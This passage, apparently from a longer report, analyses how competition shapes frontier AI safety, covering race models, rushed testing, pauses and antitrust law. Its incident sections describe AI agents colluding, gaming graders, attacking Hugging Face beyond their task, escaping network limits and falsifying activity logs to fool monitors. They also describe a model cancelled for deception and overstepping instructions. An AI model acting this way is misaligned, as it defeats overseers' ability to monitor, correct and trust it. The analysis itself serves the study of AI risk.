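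The companies differ most in how easily their chief executives can be removed. Shareholders can't vote out Zuckerberg or Musk against his will. Altman and Amodei are easier to remove because each answers to a board he doesn't control, and OpenAI's board has already tried to remove Altman. But voters can't remove the few directors and trustees who could dismiss either man.

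## Why competing developers may cut safety when none of them wants to

Even a founder whom nobody can outvote has to think about rivals. Economists and philosophers use simple mathematical models to study how competing developers can all end up taking risks that none of them wanted.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

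Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds the rival winning. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It has two options:

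- If it overtakes, its AI works with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth s − D.
- If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower.

Holding back is at least as good when (1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. If the leader were any safer than that, the follower would overtake. If it were less safe, it would run an extra risk for nothing. The leader's safety is therefore the smaller of 1 and D/e, which is the formula in the paper. For a lead of 0.2 it gives:

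| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, so winning would be worth 0.2. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (half of 0.4), so the follower has no reason to overtake.

The follower never wins this race, but it determines how safe the leader can be without losing. Doubling the lead reduces the risk as much as halving the enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and maximum enmity, the leader would run a 60% risk, the same as in the middle row.

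### More teams, more information

Armstrong and colleagues then let chance decide how capable each team is and compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
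| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding more teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, one reason is that the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

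Knowing more about capabilities can also lead teams to cut safety. A team that knows no team's capability, including its own, has only a small chance of winning by cutting safety slightly, whereas a team that sees a rival just behind knows how much the cut matters. But this effect depends on enmity too, and more information can instead lower the risk. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, two teams run a 56% risk if each knows only its own capability and a 42% risk if everyone's capability is public.

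Later work weakens the result further. In the original model the fastest team always wins, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a slower team sometimes wins. In this version, public information is riskier than private information only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, the main effect of openness is that rivals who discover they are far apart compete less. Frontier research involves a good deal of luck, so the 2013 result is a weak argument for secrecy.

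Sharing research findings has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In this model, if each laboratory published every finding immediately, all three would slow to the pace they would choose together, because none could get ahead. Gan accepts that real releases fall well short of this, since they come late and laboratories keep some research private.

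In Gan's model, racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power that each laboratory uses to make models more capable extends this to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, its rivals slow down less than they would under a common limit. Requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, cuts the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the percentages themselves.

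*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, competing firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most work) even though they expect reaching it to do them more harm than good. Dividing the same resources among more firms also moves money from safety to speed.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

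In these models developers choose how much safety to give up. A simpler question is whether to pace or race at all. Suppose two developers face the choice once, and each gets the following payoff:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If a developer thinks its rival will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is the better choice only if 4p is more than 2 + p, or p is above two thirds. A developer that prefers a shared slowdown to every other outcome will therefore still race if it thinks its rival is only 60% likely to pace.

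This is the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to settle for a hare. It has two stable outcomes, one where both developers pace themselves and one where both race, because in either case neither gains by changing course alone.

If the 3 becomes a 5, racing alone is worth more than pacing together. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from pacing, whatever the value of p. The developer races whether or not it trusts its rival, and so does the rival. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and more trust can't solve it because each developer would gain most by racing against a rival it knew would pace.

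A penalty can make pacing the better choice whatever the rival does. If a government fined any developer 3 for racing, racing would be worth 2 against a rival that paces and −1 against one that races, while pacing would be worth 4 and 0. The fine must be enforceable against both developers, which is easier to arrange between two American companies than between an American and a Chinese one.

### Which game are they playing?

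*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes AI as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the first developer to reach advanced capabilities may capture the entire market, and that one that holds back while others accelerate becomes obsolete. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is closer to a stag hunt. Racing could start a war, produce an AI that nobody controls, or give a handful of people enough power to overthrow their own government. If those risks are large enough, neither country would want to race as long as it believed that the other wouldn't. Landemore and Tang's case for a citizens' assembly as a witness depends on the same stag-hunt interpretation.

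Much of this disagreement is about how great the danger is. Suppose racing alone is worth 6 if all goes well and nothing after a disaster, and the other payoffs stay the same. At a 10% risk of disaster, racing alone is worth 5.4 on average, which is more than the 4 from pacing together, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 40%, racing alone is worth 3.6, so the game is a stag hunt. The game changes at a risk of one third, where racing alone and pacing together are both worth 4.

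If the danger is small enough, there may be no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the unsafe option can expect 68 points each, compared with 59 if both always play safe, before counting the risk of losing everything. As long as that risk is below about 13%, both players are better off racing than playing safe, which is roughly how Huang sees the AI industry.

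The size of the lead and the value of winning matter too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either pause or race towards superintelligence. Both race when they are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than a catastrophe, and both pause when they fear catastrophe enough. In between, they may need to trust each other in order to pause, or the leader may pause while the country behind races because it sees a chance to win. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain, and so does moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

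Developers' own statements are only limited evidence of which game they are in. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed. A sincere yes describes a stag hunt, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would have a reason to give the same answer, since it would gain most if everyone else paused while it continued.

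### What verification and trust can do

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of a government that puts its own survival first and races anyway. The government sees a 10% chance that building a superintelligence will end in disaster, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it holds back. It considers domination by the rival as bad as a disaster, so it builds. If inspectors could convince it that there was only a 5% chance of the rival building one, it would hold back.

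Verification can also reduce a developer's loss if it wrongly expects its rival to pace. In the stag hunt above, a developer that paces alone gets 0. If it could quickly detect that its rival was racing and speed up again, it might get 1 instead. Pacing would then be the better choice if the probability that the rival also paces were above one half, rather than two thirds.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, pacing together permanently isn't stable. At a middle level, both racing and pacing are stable, and at a high level pacing is stable but unrestrained racing isn't. Pacing often requires the leader to give up its lead by waiting for the follower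 to catch up.

Hidden internal models make pacing harder in the middle range. If safety knowledge advances at half a firm's top speed, a firm that secretly races for four months before its rival notices gains a lead worth two months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten this delay. That is a stronger reason for having evaluators than checking one company's promises, but they can shorten the delay only if rivals learn how far the company has got. Rivals can learn only part of this from METR's redacted reports on Anthropic.

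Faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be one that never stops. With very little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, two firms willing to stop may stop together or race forever. More trust makes racing forever less likely, and when the odds that a rival is willing to stop are twice the required level, the chance of racing forever is at most a quarter.

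If firms learn quickly when a rival stops, each has more reason to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow. But each also has more reason to wait for the other, and if both wait, neither stops. In one modeled example with moderate trust, the firms can stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. Stopping fails at delays between about 0.56 and 2.3, and becomes workable again below 0.56. Real pauses are easier to reverse than those in the model, as OpenAI's two short ones were, so a real company risks less by going first. But real companies do doubt each other, and a slightly better view of a rival may only give them a reason to wait.

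### What the models leave out

In the 2013 model, a disaster harms every team equally, whoever causes it. Suppose liability made the team responsible also lose as much as it would have gained from success. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader could then raise its safety level to 0.7, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 30%. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety level to 0.5, which would give it an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 1, no better than letting the leader win. This works only for damage the company could pay for, so it would not cover the worst catastrophes.

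Reputation could have a similar effect, because a developer that breaks a public promise may lose customers, staff and the trust of its rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* counts a public statement as a relatively weak form of commitment. Such a promise is probably weakest when breaking it would win the race, since the winner may no longer need its rivals' trust.

The models also treat safety as a cost, but some safety work improves the product. Businesses want an assistant that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so a developer would pay for that work without any agreement. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against rare disasters that would mostly harm other people, so competition can improve everyday reliability without reducing the largest risks.

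Safety research may also depend on having advanced models to study. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes, as part of the case for racing, the argument that if alignment progress comes mainly from progress at the frontier, slowing frontier development also slows alignment. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead assumes that safety knowledge grows at the same rate however fast the firms go. Amodei's case for an extra year or two of study falls between these positions, since it depends on already having today's models.

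Developers act on what they believe about the risks, and they can be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American fears of a German atomic bomb helped to drive the Manhattan Project, although Germany was not close to building one. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. Developers can also disagree about the danger. One may see a stag hunt, in which it would keep its safety measures if its rival did the same, while the rival sees no danger and races anyway. Verification can show the first developer that its rival is racing, but it can't give the rival a reason to stop.

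## What competition has done to testing and release dates

If the race models are right, developers should test less when a rival is close behind. Journalists have reported several rushed tests since 2023, but a company can also rush because its investors are impatient or its chief executive has already promised a date. How strongly each case supports the models therefore depends on how much testing the company gave up and whether there is evidence that a rival was the reason.

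### Rushed launches from 2023 to 2025

Google had been cautious about releasing chatbots until OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted and had created a fast track for its ethics reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft unveiled one for its Bing search engine the next day. Microsoft's chief executive said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Within ten days of the unveiling, Microsoft capped the length of Bing's conversations because the chatbot had made threats and declarations of love in long ones.

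Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that the head of Google's ethics reviews had overruled staff who thought Bard wasn't ready, though she said a group of senior leaders made the decision. Google changed its procedures soon after ChatGPT came out, which is strong evidence that rivals caused the haste. But nobody outside the companies has shown how many days of testing either company cut.

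OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that staff had to squeeze the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the date. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch ahead of Google's event, and a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams. Later that month, OpenAI listed ten safety practices it said it actively used, the first of which was testing models before release. Both the launch date and the insiders' accounts suggest that OpenAI hurried because of Google. However, the insiders were anonymous, and without the original test plan outsiders can't tell how much longer the tests would otherwise have taken.

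The largest reported cut in testing time was at OpenAI. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with o3, whereas testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, and the framework it published shortly afterwards relied on automated tests backed by in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder. Automation can make testing much faster, but one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities had come to light only after two months, and a tester with less than a week would have missed them.

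Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the weakest of these cases. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published a short summary of its safety tests about three weeks later. The documentation was late, but that doesn't show that Google skipped any tests, and no insider has said that a rival caused the delay.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team told Amodei that people might be able to use the model to create biological weapons, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Anthropic had to decide whether to delay the release. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

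The staff who tested for such dangers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. They began testing in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts and offered to finish in 72 hours by going without sleep. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late.

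Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition, but the team still spent about twice as long as it had first offered. The staff themselves had offered to rush, so a company can end up with shorter tests even if no executive asks for them. The account relies heavily on Amodei. The delay was also short and ended well, and Anthropic would have faced a much harder decision if the model had turned out to be dangerous and needed months of extra work.

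### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks are supposed to settle such choices in advance. Among the features that companies' frameworks have in common, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each also reserved the right to do less if their rivals do less:

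| Company and date | When the exception applies | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |

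The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's unguarded model, safeguards on another company's model will prevent fewer attacks, but the second company's customers will still face slower service and refused requests.

Before OpenAI relaxes anything under its clause, it must confirm that the level of risk has changed, tell the public, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. That last condition would stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their protections in response to each other, because neither could go below the other. But both could still lower their protections to just above the level of a third company that had no such rule.

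In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, except in an extreme emergency. The October 2024 version included the broader exception in the table. In version 3, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It now promises to delay development if it believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Otherwise it aims to match or exceed their safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead.

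This effect of competition on a safety rule is unusually well documented, because Anthropic itself gave competition as the reason for the change. The change doesn't show that Anthropic has tested any particular model for less time. But if every developer adopted the new condition, only the leader would have to stop, and in a close race each company could plausibly say that another was ahead. In return, Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports, which have given METR material to check.

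### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees told top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints the New York Times investigation that revealed the exchange. Times reporters saw the messages, and the employees told them that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

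The investigation also found a wider pattern. Independent researchers said they had discovered flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company ignored their reports at first. According to The New York Times, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

The break-in happened in July, during a test of how well models could attack software. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many of those looking for a way to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They worked together on ways to fool the grading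 program, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR thinks they attacked it mainly to learn how the grading worked. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway.

Better monitoring could probably have given OpenAI time to intervene. The agents set up their main message board on the evening of 8 July and began the attack on the 11th, more than two days later. In August OpenAI introduced a system meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It also conceded in its technical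 report on the incident that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Monitoring can fail, though. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful falsifications. Fortune (2026) also points out that the monitors read a model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect its real aims.

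The new system also requires more computing power, which may help explain the executives' answer. OpenAI estimates an increase of roughly 20% for the work the system covers. If chips were the only limit, a ten-day test would take twelve days. That delay matters to a company in a hurry, but OpenAI later lost far more time by pausing for two weeks.

The emails are strong evidence that release dates limited monitoring, but weaker evidence about competition, because the answer The New York Times reported mentions a schedule but no rival. A company without competitors can also have a launch date. Competition is a plausible reason for OpenAI's schedule, since Anthropic and Google were releasing their own models at the time, but the published evidence doesn't prove it.

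METR's investigation can't settle the matter either. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Under the agreed terms, the team did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it noted in the text any removal that was important to the conclusions.

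Haste explains only part of the incident, because it doesn't account for the reduced safeguards or the impossible tasks. The employees' warning was about monitoring, so the clearest effect of the rushed schedule was that OpenAI lost a chance to notice what was happening.

### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI slowed down after the break-in. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It used its two-week pause in training to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

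OpenAI's public tone changed too. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Willison, 2026). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he hoped the industry would slow down.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned the training run. The public learned of the pause on 25 September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that hours before that, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing unexpected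 behaviour by its agents on US government websites. OpenAI told Condon it expected to have to pause again.

The pause lasted until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also had its strongest models attack the new defences, and the models found further ways out, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes.

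OpenAI released new products despite both pauses. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, in the week after the second pause began (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, a level that requires stronger safeguards (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). The company had recognized by 7 August that Astra might reach that level, and it released the model less than eight weeks later.

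OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The cancellation probably didn't set OpenAI back much in the race. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers waited perhaps a few weeks longer for an upgrade.

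Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems because of a mistake in the test network's setup. Two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

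Developers have also held models back at other times, for different reasons:

| When | What the company held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI kept back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for nine months | Fear of misuse |
| 2022 | Anthropic kept the first Claude for safety research | A wish not to speed up the field |
| February 2025 | Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a short time | A worrying test result |
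| April 2026 | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | The model's skill at finding software flaws |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation for 11 days | An agent's unauthorised internet access |
| September 2026 | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

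Companies delayed or restricted these releases before the models had caused any known harm. OpenAI paused training after its agents had escaped their limits, although in September OpenAI caught the agent before it did any known damage. One likely reason for the difference is that companies routinely review a model before release but had no comparable review during training and internal testing, where the Hugging Face incident began.

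Rivals could still affect how long a company delayed a release. Anthropic explained in 2023 that it began deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Once OpenAI had publicly shown what a chatbot could do, keeping Claude private did much less to slow the field. So competition ended this delay, but nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests that it also reduced testing.

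OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret, because it came after two months of public alarm about Hugging Face. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have cancelled the model earlier in the year, when its executives were telling staff to keep the tests on schedule.

### What a fair test would need

To find out whether competition shortens testing, researchers would need to compare the testing a company did on each model with a test plan written before it knew when its rivals would launch. Suppose a developer planned 30 days of testing for each of 20 models. It completed an average of 27 days when no rival launched a similar model in that time, and 20 when one did. Competition would then probably account for seven of the ten days lost when a rival launched, since the other three were lost even without a launch.

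Unexpected launches would be the best evidence of competition's effects, because companies often plan their release dates around each other, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-4o. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised its American rivals with R1, and Altman responded that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He openly said that a competitor had changed his release dates, but he didn't say that OpenAI would test those models less, and it may have had finished models waiting.

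On its own, the number of days a company spends on testing is a poor measure of how well it tests. A company could finish sooner and miss nothing because it had automated half its tests. Another could keep to its planned dates but leave most of its test runs unmonitored. Researchers should also measure the share of planned tests completed, the share of test runs monitored, and the number of serious problems found only after release.

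Records that show how often companies rush or hold back models would have to include every model, whether the company released it early, on time, late or never. Outsiders now hear about haste mainly from unhappy employees, and about restraint mainly from companies that want credit for it. These accounts may all be accurate and still give a misleading idea of how common haste and restraint are.

Lack of access is the main obstacle to finding out how competition has affected testing and release dates. The Decoder reports that METR says independent investigators of an incident need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. To study the effect of competition, they would also need internal messages about release dates. US congressional investigators had such messages when they examined how competition with Airbus hurried Boeing's 737 MAX, and California's lawsuit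 against OpenAI may make some of that company's messages public. More simply, each developer could give its test plan to an embedded evaluator before a release. Afterward, the evaluator could publish how much of the plan the company had completed, without revealing dangerous details of the results.

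## The attempt to slow down in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, the heads of four leading American developers publicly agreed that frontier AI should advance more slowly. By December, their companies still had no joint limit on the pace of development. Several people and institutions had the power to block such a limit, but each company could have slowed down without anyone's permission.

### Agreement within hours

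Trent (2026) recounts in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned days before Amodei published his essay, warning that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at the company, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei the same day. Parekh adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft and names Huang as the dissenter. The leaders agreed on a general aim more than on a plan. Amodei's three steps included limits on the rate of progress, but he didn't specify the limits, and he and Altman disagreed about whether they needed the government at all. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes both men. Amodei wanted Washington to mediate the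 companies' discussions or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law.

OpenAI acted on that view quickly. On 15 September it confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A week later, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

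By then Trump had called the warnings a hoax, and Sacks had refused to relax antitrust law for what he considered a cartel. Neither told any company it had to keep going at full speed, and Sacks had no objection to a company slowing down alone.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On Friday 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Musk's Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they argue that subscriptions are worth less when rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would require.

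The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their complaint about who is deciding is therefore close to Karpf's complaint against Amodei, though they make it as customers who want better products.

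By early December there was no reported ruling in the case.

### What rivals may agree on

The main American law on such agreements is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids companies to restrain trade by agreement. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between rivals as illegal whatever the reasons for them, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against any benefits to it. A company that decides on its own to slow down breaks neither rule, even if its rivals then do the same.

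Slower progress may not count as limiting output, because the four companies could sell as many subscriptions as before and customers would lose only future improvements. The closest precedent is a 1969 case in which the US Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing to hold back the development of smog-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt, so no court decided the question, but the government clearly thought a pact to innovate more slowly could break the law.

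Unlike the carmakers' pact, which made the air dirtier, a pact between AI developers might make people safer, but this would help the developers in court less than one might expect. Amodei's case for pacing is largely that competition is dangerous, and in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether a similar argument was true. A professional society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that Congress had chosen competition, and that an industry that thinks competition is dangerous must take the argument to Congress.

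Joint safety standards are much easier to defend. Rivals routinely write them for products such as wiring and medical equipment, and courts usually apply the rule of reason. But the standard must actually be about safety. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical cables filled a standards meeting with recruits who voted against a competing plastic pipe. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust judgment that the plastic-pipe maker had won against one of the steel-pipe makers.

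The same four companies could therefore be quite safe or in serious trouble, depending on what they agreed:

| What the developers do | How a court would probably see it |
|---|---|
| Each announces its own pause, with no agreement | Lawful |
| They jointly ask Congress to limit all of them | Lawful, because the law protects petitions to government |
| They write common safety tests through an open process | Usually lawful under the rule of reason |
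| They agree to release no model that fails the tests | Defensible if the tests measure safety, less so if they mainly cause delay or shut out a competitor |
| They agree to start no large training run for six months | Very risky, and possibly illegal whatever the reason |

The subscribers say the companies have already gone too far. To win, they must prove that there was an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required complaints to include facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Four chief executives endorsed the same proposal on the same day, which is more than similar behaviour, but a court could still find that they had only expressed an opinion. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative law blog, notes that the subscribers allege the coordination began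 months earlier. Evidence of private talks about specific limits would help the subscribers far more than anything the executives posted in public.

The subscribers must also show that they lost something, which will be hard if the companies never slowed down much. If they win, the law triples their damages. Suppose a pact had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year. Their loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million. Companies of this size could pay that, but their executives may worry more about prison, because the Sherman Act is also a criminal law, with sentences of up to ten years.

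### What a waiver would change

Amodei asked for a waiver without saying what kind, and the kinds differ greatly. The Justice Department can write a company a letter saying it doesn't intend to sue over a particular plan. Such a letter would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so it would not have stopped the subscribers' lawsuit.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers much better protection. It lets the president's officials sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors, who then have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims for actions taken under it. The attorney general must find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this procedure for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Congress could also pass an exemption for AI safety, with whatever limits it chose.

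Any waiver that protects a joint slowdown would therefore need either the president's support or an act of Congress, which the president could veto. A waiver for "safety conversations" would also be narrower than Amodei's plan requires. The companies could use it to compare their tests and incidents, but it would not let them adopt the limits on the rate of progress that his second step includes.

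Hanley and Rao, writing in Washington Monthly, call the exemption request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Their proposal assumes that useful talks don't need an exemption, and the law mostly supports that assumption. Companies can already publish their safety research, write open standards and lobby for binding limits, and Altman himself said there was no need to wait. An exemption would make the biggest difference to agreements among the leading companies to hold back together, which are the agreements customers have most reason to fear.

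The request for an antitrust exemption may still have been honest. If Amodei is right that the industry needs an extra year or two, somebody has to agree on a limit, and companies that did so without an exemption would be taking a serious legal risk. A better criticism is that he could have asked the government to set the limit itself, as he did in November, since that needs no exemption.

### The White House Accord

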